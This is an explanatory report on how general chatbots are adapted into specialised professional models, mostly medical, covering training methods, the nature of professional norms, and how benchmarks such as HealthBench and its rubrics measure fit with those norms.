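# Specialised chatbots for the professions, and how their future users shape the norms they follow

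## How a general chatbot is turned into a specialised one

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text one small piece (a "token") at a time. Its output depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set these by training the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, then training it further to answer requests. General-purpose models, such as those behind the best-known chatbots, get this training on a wide range of subjects. To make a specialised model, developers take a general-purpose one, called the starting model, and train it further for one profession or task, such as answering clinicians' questions, drafting legal text or tutoring.

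A hospital that wants a chatbot for its doctors often cannot simply subscribe to one. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, argue that in Germany data protection rules push hospitals towards models that run on their own machines, and that limited hardware then favours small ones. So the hospital downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) and has to decide how to adapt it. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the options by whether they change the weights. A law firm or a school could take the same steps, but the results below are nearly all medical and may not apply to other professions.

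### Leaving the weights alone

The cheapest option is to write instructions in a system prompt, a text that the model receives before every conversation. The prompt can specify who the users are, when to refer a patient onward and how to show evidence. A doctor can read it, object to it and rewrite it without knowing any machine learning. Another option is retrieval, in which software finds documents relevant to a user's question and gives them to the model to use in its answer.

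Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan did both. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes a service that has run on the hospital's closed network since September 2026. The service uses Kimi K2.6, a general-purpose open-weight model with about a trillion weights. The system prompt sets out in some detail how the model should respond to its users (mainly physicians), what it should handle and how it should show its evidence. For instance, when the model reads a scanned form, it must not fill in an unclear number with a plausible value. The document collection holds 7,954 files, including fee rules, clinical guidelines and the hospital's manuals.

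The development team wrote 180 questions about the hospital's documents and graded the answers automatically. The model got 10.7% right with no documents, 81.3% with ten passages from a single search, and 97.2% when it could search and read the documents itself. Nearly all of that last gain came from questions that required filtering or counting. The same model had scored 480 out of 500 on Japan's 2026 medical licensing examination, so it lacked the hospital's own information, which general medical training would not have supplied. Enda and colleagues have not yet evaluated whether the service helps the staff.

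LLENS is a specialised product without a specialised model inside it. A product is the whole system a profession buys or uses, including the model, prompts, documents, search tools and screens. A specialised model is only a set of retrained weights, which might be part of such a product or published on its own. People often confuse the two, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. If a clinical product beats a well-known chatbot, the reason may be its document collection. Testing whether the extra training had any effect requires comparing the specialised model with the model it was trained from, using the same prompt and documents for both.

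### More reading: continued pretraining

If the hospital does want to change the model's weights, it can use continued pretraining to add knowledge and vocabulary. This trains the model to predict the next token, as in the original pretraining, but on text from one field.

Doll and colleagues built a German medical corpus to specialise general language models. A language model labelled about 260,000 web pages as medical or non-medical, and three people checked a sample of 100. A small classifier trained on those labels then picked 7.3 million medical documents out of 428 million. Training on these documents raised a 7-billion-weight model's average score on four German medical tests from 59.1% to 64.9%, but made it worse at following instructions. Blending its weights with those of the starting model partly repaired that, though the adapted models still mixed languages and gave longer answers.

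In a follow-up, *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues trained eight models on this corpus and tested each at 18 points during training. A model judge (a language model that grades answers in place of a person) compared the answers with those of the starting model. The preference score reached 90% of its eventual gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while accuracy on multiple-choice questions took 3.5 billion. Clarity and helpfulness levelled off early, but factuality kept improving to the end. Partway through training, a model can therefore sound like a doctor without knowing more medicine than before. The gap in timing is only a tendency (p = 0.06, from six models) and no clinician read the answers, but it is a good reason not to trust a specialised model just because it impressed people in a demonstration. Doll and colleagues suggest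 adding retrieval where precise facts matter most.

Professionals have little say at this step. They could choose the corpus or remove documents that describe outdated practice, but it contains millions of documents, so software does the sorting.

### Example answers: supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the hospital collects requests paired with good answers and trains the model to give similar answers. This is the most direct way for professionals to shape the model, since they can write or correct the answers it learns from.

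Fine-tuning is a poor way to teach facts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on short factual questions, half of which it could already answer. Within one or two passes through the examples, it had learned the format. Then it began to learn the new facts, and its accuracy on other facts it already knew fell by about 15 percentage points. When the researchers left the unfamiliar facts out of the training, accuracy held steady. A penalty that kept the model's outputs close to those of an earlier copy reduced the drop to about 2 points.

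The examples do teach the model when to answer, how much detail to give and how confidently to put it. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) showed how strong this effect is in *Stick to What You Know*. They took 3,468 ordinary example answers and removed the claims that the starting model could not consistently recall, sometimes replacing the whole answer with a refusal. They then asked the trained models for biographies of 500 people. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model declined 4 times, and evidence supported 36% of its claims. After training on the trimmed answers, it declined 252 times, and evidence supported 56% of its claims, but it gave about half as many supported facts in total. Neither experiment was medical, but they imply fairly clearly that even excellent answers from the hospital's senior doctors may teach the model to make things up if those answers are full of details it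 has never absorbed.

Developers often get the training examples from another model. *KMed-31B Technical Report*, by the KMed team at the Korean company NAVER (2026), describes the full process for building a model that an institution can run on its own hardware. The team simulated 50,000 conversations with clinicians and had Kimi-K3, a larger general-purpose model, write the answers. They prompted it to look for missing information that could change the answer, ask about it, avoid inventing details about the patient and check the request for mistaken premises. The professional standard entered the training through that prompt, so the people who wrote it chose the standard.

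### Choices between answers: preference tuning

Preference tuning uses pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, so unlike training on single examples, it also shows the model what to avoid. It makes answers like the chosen one more likely than answers like the rejected one. Some methods train the chatbot directly on these pairs. An older method first trains a separate reward model to predict people's choices, then tunes the chatbot to score well on it. In medical dialogue, according to *PrivMedChat* (2026), the reward model stands in for clinical preferences about things like safety, empathy and when to escalate.

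In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of tuning on two small general-purpose models. Supervised fine-tuning was enough for a simple task, spotting descriptions of a urinary tract infection. It raised one model's F1 score (which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms) from 0.63 to 0.98, and preference tuning added nothing. When the task was to decide whether a physician or a medical assistant should answer a patient's message, supervised fine-tuning raised the score only from 0.55 to 0.58, and preference tuning then raised it to 0.74.

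A single physician had sorted all 1,800 patient messages. For a third task, summarising discharge notes, the preferred summaries came from GPT-4 and the rejected ones from the weaker Llama 2, so the model was learning to write more like GPT-4. *MedXIAOHE* (2026) sends an example to medically trained annotators only when several models disagree about it or the facts remain doubtful. The annotators then check and rank the candidate answers.

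Supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning together may not give a hospital what it needs. For *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) worked with a public hospital that wanted drafts of inpatient notes. Over five months and three rounds of feedback, physicians defined the parts of their own note templates and tried out the drafts. A model tuned in both ways on the hospital's own notes reliably reproduced their style but kept failing on the parts that required clinical judgement, such as the assessment and the plan.

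### Practice with a grader: reinforcement learning

Nagar and colleagues used a version of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same question, a grader scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. This requires a way to tell which answers are better, but no one has to write a perfect answer. The grader can be an answer key if the question has a single right answer. For open questions, it is usually a model that scores answers against a rubric (a list of checkable criteria).

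For each case, a language model read the whole record of a past hospital stay, including what the care team did next, and used it to write the rubric. The model being trained saw only the earlier part of the record. An 8-billion-weight model scored 75% of the available points before this training, 52% after supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, and 78% after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the score because the model learned to give short answers like the reference ones. The same kind of grader supplied both the training signal and the final score, which favours reinforcement learning.

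Physicians defined the templates, and four of them also marked the rubric criteria as suitable or not and compared answers without knowing which model had written them. Their corrections were then used as examples for the model that writes the rubrics. By then the physicians were already grading a trained CLR-voyance model, so the corrections seem to have come too late to shape it. In daily use, doctors choose which parts of a note the model drafts, and they accept or edit each draft before saving it.

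The KMed team measured what each training stage contributed on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health conversations with criteria written by physicians. The starting model scored 23 out of 100. Supervised fine-tuning added 7.6 points, reinforcement learning against fixed rubrics added 12.5, and a last round with rubrics generated during training added 3.1. The finished model combines the model trained in these stages with others trained for examination questions and diagnosis. It roughly doubled the starting model's scores on hedging (25 to 50) and asking for missing context (23 to 47), and raised the score on emergency referrals from 32 to 53. Its scores on four multiple-choice medical tests rose by at most 2.5 points. So the training mainly changed how the model behaves towards a person with a problem, and had much less effect on what it can recall in an examination.

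Longer answers tend to meet more criteria, though, and these scores are not adjusted for length. When the team rewarded every criterion separately, the model's answers grew to about twice the length of those from a model trained with one overall score, and its length-adjusted score on HealthBench Hard was 4, compared with 32 for the other model. A model judge also did all the grading, and language models wrote the training rubrics. The main medical basis for the simulated patients was the list of clinical skills for Korea's licensing examination.

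### The case for specialising

The argument for taking all this trouble rests on five premises.

1. Professions have norms of their own, beyond being helpful and correct.
2. General training does not teach those norms well enough.
3. Further training can teach what is missing.
4. Experts can supply the signal for that training.
5. The gain outweighs what the model loses, and what the work costs.

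All five claims have to hold, and the one about general training is the most likely to go out of date, since each new general-purpose model could disprove it. KMed's starting model gives the claim some support. It correctly answered 93% of questions in the style of the American licensing examination, yet scored 9 out of 100 for awareness of context on HealthBench Hard. That score is low partly because the test uses conversations chosen because even leading models handle them badly. But the example answers that taught KMed to ask questions and check premises came from a general-purpose model with a good prompt. So at least one general-purpose model could already behave this way when told to, and a hospital able to run a model of that size might need only the prompt.

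Researchers have disagreed for years about whether further training helps. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that small clinical models clearly beat larger general models given only a few examples in the prompt. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, 2024) compared ten medical language models with the models they were built from. On questions about clinical notes, the medical versions won in 27% of cases and did significantly worse in 57%. Most of them had been adapted through continued pretraining on biomedical text, and the tests had right answers, so the result is strong evidence against relying on such training to add knowledge, but much weaker evidence about its effect on conduct.

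Experts supplied less of the training signal in the recipes above than one might expect. Language models wrote most of the examples and rubrics, and physicians mainly checked, ranked or labelled. That could be a sensible use of physicians' scarce time, but it means that good results from these models are only weak evidence about what expert judgement adds.

Specialised models vary a good deal in how much general ability they lose. *Baichuan-M1* (2025) reports that it was hard to improve a well-trained model's medicine without damaging its general abilities, and its team built a new model from scratch. Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues (2025), in *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs*, devoted a fifth of their training examples to general tasks to guard against forgetting. The version of KMed-31B that answers without first writing out its reasoning lost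 2.7 points on a test of following instructions and 2.6 on one of operating other software, but when the team applied the same recipe to a different starting model, that model improved on all six general tests. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues name the starting model as the main competitor of any medical model built on it. Specialised weights that a hospital has paid for will face that competition again with each new release of the general model.

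## What a professional norm is and how to measure fit with it

The case for specialising starts from the claim that professions have their own norms. A professional norm is a standard of conduct that members of a profession expect one another to meet, whether or not it is written down. Examples are asking about allergies before prescribing, keeping a client's secrets, and telling a patient when the evidence for a treatment is weak. Colleagues could fairly criticise a doctor who breaks a norm, even if no harm results.

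A chatbot's answer fits a professional norm if a competent professional could have given the same answer in the same situation without deserving reproach. This standard applies even though the chatbot does not belong to a profession and no regulator can strike it off.

### Kinds of norm

Legal duties are the norms that courts and regulators enforce, such as the duty to protect patients' data. Written codes come from professional associations and employers. Practice guidelines recommend what to do in particular situations. Many standards of good work are unwritten, and people learn them by watching colleagues and being corrected. Local custom is how one hospital, firm or country does things, such as which drug its doctors try first.

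*Align on the Fly* (2023), an early project that used retrieval to give chatbots rules to follow, shows how unevenly people have written these norms down. Its team collected about 954,000 legal rules from Chinese government databases but only 2,376 professional rules, from the guidelines of 57 companies and associations. One of these, from the financial company S&P Global, tells employees to consider whether accepting a gift would make their decisions look improperly influenced. Under social morality, the team filed a rule that a water safety instructor should teach flotation with practical demonstrations, such as using a raft. This is really an unwritten standard of good teaching that the team had GPT-4 put into words. A model that learns its norms from documents will probably learn many laws but few unwritten professional standards.

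*Health Information Standardisation as a basis for Learning Health Systems* (2020) describes guidelines as statements developed systematically from evidence, experience and consensus to assist decisions about care in specific circumstances. They range from international guidelines, which tend to be general, to those that a hospital or clinic writes for its own use. Although guidelines look like rules, they only assist decisions, so a doctor with a good reason can depart from them, which is not usually true of a legal duty.

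### Knowledge, taste and results

Professionals can know what they should do but fail to do it. A doctor may know that a drug is dangerous in kidney disease and still prescribe it without checking the patient's kidney function. KMed's starting model similarly did better on examinations than on awareness of context.

Norms also differ from an expert's personal preferences. One senior doctor wants short answers with bullet points, while another wants full paragraphs. A reasonable test is whether a competent colleague who did otherwise would be doing something wrong. If not, the expert has expressed a preference, and a model trained on it learns that expert's taste.

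Following a norm does not guarantee a good result for the client. Sending a man with crushing chest pain to hospital is right even if he turns out to have indigestion, because the norm depends on what the doctor could know at the time. Similarly, a lawyer can prepare a case properly and still lose it. But results over many cases still matter. If a practice does not help patients, the profession should change it.

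### Three hard cases

When a guideline recommends a drug that a rural clinic cannot obtain, the clinic's doctors do not breach the professional norm by using another, because colleagues expect the best care the situation allows. The doctor should choose the best available alternative, tell the patient, and refer the patient elsewhere if the difference is serious. A chatbot that just repeats the recommended drug matches the guideline but does not meet the norm. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own reference standard, *BMJ Best Practice*, whose US and international editions mainly reflect rich countries. Tests, essential drugs and patterns of disease differ substantially in poorer ones. Doctors still need a good reason to depart from a guideline, and never having used a drug at the clinic is a much weaker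 reason than being unable to get it.

The second case is a lawyer whose client asks whether she can dismiss an employee. A lawyer who knows employment law perfectly can still act wrongly by answering at once, without asking how long the employee has worked there, what the contract says and what happened. This norm governs when to use knowledge, so stating the law correctly is not enough to satisfy it. While facts are still missing, the lawyer can explain the general position, say what it depends on and ask for the rest. A chatbot can do the same, but one that always asks five questions first would be useless to a client who only wanted to know what a term means.

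The tutoring case is harder because the norm goes against what the pupil wants. A pupil asks for the answer to an equation and the tutor offers a hint instead. General training to be helpful would favour giving the answer, and the pupil would probably rate that answer higher. The tutor is still doing the job properly, since the purpose is for the pupil to learn. But the hint is no longer justified if the pupil has been stuck for half an hour, or if the user is an engineer who only needs the number. A norm therefore depends on the role and its purpose, so the same reply can fit one role and not another.

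### What the measures capture

Examination questions are easy to mark and test knowledge fairly well, but they normally supply all the relevant facts, so they don't test whether a model would have asked for them. In *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewing MedQA, a set of questions from licensing examinations, found one about a man with chest pain that refers to a missing heart tracing. A good doctor would ask to see the tracing, but a model that does so gets no points, while one that guesses may get a point. Examinations have also become too easy to separate the best models. When the InclusionMed Collaboration (2026), in *InclusionMed*, re-ran eight medical benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) on eight current models, it had to drop three knowledge tests because scores had bunched near the top.

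Guideline concordance is the share of a model's answers that agree with a published guideline. Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu (2026), in *How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines?*, turned a guideline on preserving the living tissue inside damaged teeth into 26 yes-or-no questions. Two people each put the questions to four general chatbots three times a day for three days, with and without a line telling the chatbot that it was an experienced endodontist (a specialist in root canal treatment), which produced 3,744 responses. Accuracy was high overall, but it does not distinguish between wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers. A wrong "yes" could encourage a dentist to preserve tissue when the conditions for doing so are not met, while a wrong "no" could lead to unnecessary treatment. With the extra line, Gemini gave more wrong "no" answers and DeepSeek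 gave none, though the evidence that the line affected the chatbots differently was weak (p = 0.079).

Agreement with a guideline also does not show that a model can apply it. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), which used Chinese guidelines and patient records, found that models recalled guidelines almost perfectly but made limited use of the evidence for individual patients. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) is closer to practice because it turns each of 32,155 recommendations into a conversation in which the recommendation applies. But a concordance score does not measure anything the guideline leaves out, including most unwritten standards, and a model would get full marks for recommending the drug that the rural clinic cannot get.

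In a blinded comparison, experts choose between answers without knowing who or what produced them. They can take account of things that nobody thought to write down. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes a trial in complex cardiology in which three heart specialists compared assessments by cardiologists working alone with assessments by cardiologists using an AI system. The specialists preferred the AI-assisted assessments 46.7% of the time and the unassisted ones 32.7%. However, a choice alone does not reveal the reason for it. A specialist may have noticed a missed danger or may just have liked the layout, so the preferred answer may not be the safer one.

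Professional work is meant to benefit clients, so client outcomes are the strongest evidence that a product helps. But they are slow and expensive to collect, and they depend on the patient, the staff and the rest of the system as well as the chatbot. Studies often use an intermediate measure instead, such as error rates. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, cite a deployment by OpenAI and the clinic operator Penda Health in which clinicians using an AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Fewer errors should mean healthier patients, but that needs separate evidence. Good outcomes also would not show that the chatbot followed the profession's norms, since it might help most patients while breaching the confidentiality of a few.

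### How HealthBench works

A rubric sets out in advance what a good answer must do. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025. Its 48,562 different criteria come from 262 physicians in 60 countries and 26 specialties. According to Warner and colleagues, a language model pipeline generated most of its 5,000 conversations, including the patients' and doctors' questions, from situations that physicians had listed. Others came from physicians' attempts to provoke bad answers and from common health searches on Google.

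The conversations fall under seven themes:

- emergency referrals
- asking for missing context
- adapting to health systems around the world
- health data tasks, such as writing clinical notes
- suiting the language to the user's expertise
- responding under uncertainty
- giving the right amount of detail

Each criterion also belongs to one of five "axes": accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness or instruction following. Several of these are close to the norms discussed above, and an examination would not measure them. A subset called HealthBench Consensus contains 3,671 conversations and uses 34 shared criteria that several physicians validated. The KMed team tested its model on HealthBench Hard, which contains 1,000 conversations.

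Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for errors and dangers. A model judge, originally GPT-4.1, checks whether the answer meets each one. An answer's score is the points it earns divided by the total positive points available.

Suppose a pharmacist asks what a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, can use for back pain. The rubric and the result might look like this (the case is invented):

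| Criterion | Worth | Does the answer do this? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns against ibuprofen because of the risk of bleeding | +10 | Yes | +10 |
| Asks about liver disease and other medicines | +6 | No | 0 |
| Suggests paracetamol instead | +4 | Yes | +4 |
| Gives a daily dose above the safe maximum | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The score is (10 + 4 − 8)/20 = 0.30, even though the answer gets the most important fact right and might be clear and well organised. Without the dosing error, it would have scored 0.70. The 20 in the denominator does not include the penalty, so an answer that made the error and met none of the positive criteria would score −0.40.

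A model's overall score is its average across conversations. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) explain in *JHealthBench-L* that only this average is clipped to between 0 and 1. If a model scores −0.40 on one question and 0.80 on another, its average is 0.20. The code that Ravichandran and colleagues print raises each negative score to zero before averaging, which would make the average 0.40. Published scores may therefore not be comparable unless they use the same rule.

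Ravichandran and colleagues also give a real example of a knowledgeable answer that scored poorly, from DR. INFO, the clinical assistant their own company makes. A clinician described a patient with haemophilia who was bleeding into a joint. The team had already given a clotting factor, but the patient's blood pressure was still falling. DR. INFO recommended fluids, more clotting factor and monitoring, with references, but did not tell the clinician to call for emergency help.

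On the four criteria shown, the answer earned 7 points for mentioning fluids and none for clotting factor, because the 8 points available required a specific dose. It missed the 10 points for telling the user to call for help in the first sentence or two, and had 10 points deducted for never saying so. Its score was therefore −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12. One opening sentence about calling the emergency team would have raised it to 17 out of 25, or 0.68. The rest of the medical advice would be the same, but the clinician would have read the most urgent instruction first.

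### How far to trust the rubric

The HealthBench paper reported that physicians agreed with one another between 55% and 75% of the time about whether an answer met a criterion, and that the model judge agreed with physicians about as often. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians. Each of the 29,511 items was one criterion applied to one answer, usually by two physicians, and they disagreed on 22.5% of items. That rate looks low partly because physicians marked 77% of criteria as met. Two people marking criteria at random at that rate would disagree about 35% of the time.

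Most of the variation in physicians' marks depended on the particular case. Differences between individual physicians, such as how strict they were, explained only 2.4% of it, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Physicians disagreed most often over whether an answer sought context properly (30%) and least often over hedging (19%). This fits the lawyer's case, since nearly everyone accepts that a professional should ask questions before advising, but people differ about when asking is necessary.

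Missing information or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect. Test designers could therefore reduce disagreement by supplying more facts, but probably only a little, because this factor explained only about 3% of the variation. Some of the remaining disagreement may be legitimate. *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge urgency, draws on research arguing that experts sometimes disagree because several judgements are defensible. In those cases, scoring against the majority marks a defensible answer as wrong.

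Critics also question the authority of the criteria. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench has no formal link between its criteria and graded medical evidence, and no transparent reason for giving one criterion more points than another. A Kenyan critique, summarised in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), adds that HealthBench neglects tropical diseases and reflects Western clinical assumptions. The critique proposes a benchmark based on guidelines instead, but does not run one. Guidelines would make the criteria easier to trace to a source, but would leave out some of the unwritten standards that are the best reason for asking physicians.

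The effect of local assumptions on scores can be measured. Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japan, with a language model drafting the changes and Japanese physicians correcting them, and compared the result with a plain translation. In one case about chest pain, Claude Opus 5.5 told the user to call 119, Japan's ambulance number. Its answer scored 0.51 on the translated rubric, which required Brazilian emergency numbers, and 0.84 on the Japanese one. Grading the same answers with both rubrics changed the verdict on 17.7% of the reworded criteria, compared with 7.3% when identical criteria were graded again. The ranking of 18 models hardly changed, so a hospital that looked only at the ranking would have missed the problem.

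The Japanese team also found obvious mistakes in the original rubrics. One deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions. Another awarded 7 points for advising the patient to stop a medicine and deducted 10 for the same advice, apparently because several physicians had written criteria without reconciling them. Even with the corrected criteria, two physicians marking the same answers reached a kappa of only 0.51, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

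### The successor, and what doctors score

In 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, a benchmark for clinicians' own work. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* lists its three areas as consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. The benchmark has 525 cases, selected from 15,079 real conversations between clinicians and a model, and its score is adjusted for length. In November 2026 the InclusionMed Collaboration kept this benchmark and dropped the original HealthBench, which no longer distinguished well between current models.

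The ten strongest models in that evaluation had a median score of 69 out of 100 for patient communication but 49 for safety and ethics. The median pass rate was lowest, at 66%, for criteria about gathering information and highest, at 80%, for those about adapting to the user's context and resources. At least in medicine, current models thus seem better at adapting to circumstances, as the rural clinic needs, than at gathering information, as the lawyer needs.

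Small differences in score on this benchmark mean little. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), whose company sells a competing system, found that the standard test code gave the chatbot only the user's last message, although 115 of the cases contain an earlier one. When the code sent the whole conversation, the same system's score rose from 0.61 to 0.66.

Cruz and Rey-Blanco also quote OpenAI's baseline, in which answers written by physicians scored 0.437 and OpenAI's best system scored 0.590. The physicians had unlimited time and access to the web. Doctors wrote the criteria, so it would be odd to conclude that they follow medicine's norms less well than a chatbot does.

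*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark, suggests a better explanation. Physicians at leading hospitals answered 285 cases, and other physicians marked each answer against 30 criteria. The average answer met about 10. Rubrics of this kind list most of what a full answer could usefully contain, whereas a norm is usually a minimum. A doctor who gives brief, safe and correct advice has met the minimum but will still lose most of the points.

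Zheng and colleagues use the physicians' average as a threshold. An answer that meets fewer than 10 of the 30 criteria gets no credit, and credit rises from there, so meeting 15 earns 6/21, or 0.29, instead of 0.50. On this measure, the scores of 11 leading models fell from 40–52% to 18–33%. The threshold stops a model from getting a respectable average from scattered correct points. But every criterion counts equally, so an answer can still pass after leaving out the one warning the patient needed. A threshold closer to a professional norm would require certain criteria, such as the call for help in the haemophilia case, whatever else the answer contained.

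## What specialised training changes when the starting model is the same

A specialised model can perform worse than a leading general-purpose one even though its extra training helped, because its developers started with a weaker model. Comparing it with its own starting model shows what the training changed.

A set of hard diagnostic cases shows how much this matters. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MEDSYN*, gave 18 models cases from medical journals, with scans, laboratory results and other images, and asked them to pick the final diagnosis from a list. On the 398 English cases, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a small general-purpose model, was right 33.9% of the time. HuatuoGPT-Vision, a medical model built from it, was right 38.7% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5, a leading general-purpose model, 64.6%. The medical model's deficit against Claude has two parts:

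38.7 − 64.6 = (38.7 − 33.9) + (33.9 − 64.6)

−25.9 = 4.8 − 30.7

The medical training added 4.8 points, but the starting model was 30.7 points behind Claude, so someone who saw only the total score might conclude that the training was useless. A developer can check whether the training worked by comparing the model before and after it. A hospital choosing a chatbot cares about the total score, because its doctors will read answers that reflect both the starting model and the training. Whether anyone should use the trained model depends on what other models they could run.

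Two results from 2023 are often cited in this debate, but neither compares a specialised model with the general model it started from. Wu, Irsoy and colleagues trained *BloombergGPT*, a 50-billion-parameter model, from scratch on a roughly even mixture of financial and general text, so there was no starting model to compare it with. It beat open models of similar size on financial tasks, but GPT-4 soon did better on several of the same tests. Later that year, Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft published Medprompt, a way of prompting GPT-4 without changing its weights. It shows the model worked examples similar to the question, has it write out its reasoning, and takes a vote over several attempts with the answer options in different orders. GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA this way, compared with 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model. This showed that a strong general model could overtake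 a specialised one, but not whether medical training had improved the model Google started with.

### Medical training usually helps a little

For *Medmarks*, Warner and colleagues tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks and compared six medical models with their starting models. Software can check the answers on 19 of the benchmarks, and model judges grade the other 11, which are open-ended. Each model's overall result is its win rate, the share of its comparisons with the other models that it wins. Ties count as half, and larger benchmarks count somewhat more. An average model scores 0.5.

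These are the win rates on the checkable benchmarks:

| Starting model | Medical model | Starting model's win rate | Medical model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Baichuan-M2 | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| Ling Flash 2.0 | AntAngelMed | 0.517 | 0.552 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | Baichuan-M3 | 0.603 | 0.598 |

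The sixth model, a newer version of MedGemma 4B, scored 0.376. For AntAngelMed, a short table in the paper lists nearly equal scores for the two models, 0.487 and 0.489, but the full results and the text both give the larger gain.

Five of the six medical models therefore improved on their starting models, a better result than Jeong's older comparisons suggested. But a win rate only ranks models and does not show how many more questions a model gets right. The conditions were also not quite equal. Warner and colleagues ran each model with its developer's recommended settings, and MedGemma 27B needed more than six times as much computing time as Gemma 3 27B. If that is because it writes out more reasoning before answering, some of its gain may come from the extra reasoning and not from greater medical knowledge. The Baichuan-M2 comparison has a similar problem, because the developers also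 trained that model to reason at length, which its starting model does not do.

Medical training made almost no difference to Baichuan-M3's results on checkable questions, but it raised the model's win rate on open-ended tasks from 0.516 to 0.568. KMed showed the same pattern, with a large change in how it deals with a person's problem and a small change in its examination results. Baichuan-M3 also needed about 40% less computing time than its starting model, which writes very long reasoning.

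General-purpose frontier models still led both rankings, with Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 0.663 on the checkable tasks and GPT-5.2 at 0.639 on the open-ended ones. On the open-ended tasks, Baichuan-M3 came third, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and was the best of the open-weight models tested. The comparison among open-weight models may matter most to a hospital that has to keep its data on its own machines and can afford large enough ones.

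The gains are small enough that a new general-purpose model can erase them. On the checkable tasks, Baichuan-M2 fell just behind Qwen3 30B-A3B, a newer general model of about the same size (0.552 against 0.559), though it kept its lead on the open-ended tasks (0.476 against 0.413). In the diagnostic cases that Chen and colleagues collected, the newer Qwen3-VL 8B got 40.2% right, beating both HuatuoGPT-Vision and Lingshu (36.9%), another medical model built from Qwen2.5-VL 7B. These are only two examples, but they suggest that an advantage in medical knowledge may last only until the next release, while an advantage in open-ended work might last longer.

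An average gain also hides new mistakes. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compares Gemma 3 4B, a general model, with MedGemma 4B, its medical version, on the 1,273 questions in MedQA's test set, using the same prompt and settings. MedGemma scored 53.3% and Gemma 46.4%. MedGemma correctly answered 231 questions that Gemma got wrong, but got 144 wrong that Gemma had answered correctly. Each model gave nearly the same answers when Buskila repeated the questions, so these are mostly real differences between the models. Doctors who have learned where one version tends to go wrong would have to learn again after an update, even if the new version is better overall.

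### When the model can look things up

Medical training could matter less if the model is given the right documents. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) tested this by asking models to write the conclusions of 81 published meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies of the same question. Three model judges scored each attempt from 0 to 5 against the published conclusion.

Given only the title, the general model Gemma 27B averaged 1.77 and the medical model MedGemma 27B averaged 2.17 (p = 0.004). Given the abstracts of all the original studies, they averaged 2.58 and 2.72, and the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.054). Gemma therefore scored higher with the abstracts than MedGemma did with only the title.

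Ha and colleagues conclude that documents largely neutralise the benefit of medical training, but more of the benefit remains in their other results. When the models worked from the results of a search through 25,000 abstracts, with five documents for each query, MedGemma scored 2.68 and Gemma 2.37, a gap of 0.31 compared with the original 0.40. With ten documents for each query, the gap was 0.15. Nine people with training in pharmacy, biology or biohealth also scored the conclusions for 20 of the meta-analyses. They gave MedGemma slightly higher marks both with and without the abstracts, but neither difference was significant in so small a sample. The documents clearly mattered more than the medical training, but they may not have eliminated its benefit.

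Medical training also gave no protection against bad documents. When the researchers reversed the factual claims in the abstracts, both models, like every other model in the test, turned them into fluent, false conclusions and scored about 1. A specialist reading those abstracts would at least point out that they contradict what the field believes.

Buskila, by contrast, found no significant effect from retrieval. Giving the models three passages from explanations of another medical exam raised Gemma's score by 0.9 points and lowered MedGemma's by 1.9. The most likely reason is that the passages were about medicine in general, while most of the questions require reasoning about a particular patient. The abstracts in *MedMeta* contained what the model needed to answer, as did the hospital documents at Hokkaido, where retrieval made a very large difference. Small models may also have trouble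 using extra text. Retrieval should therefore help most with questions whose answers are in the collection, and a hospital can find out fairly cheaply how many of its questions are like that.

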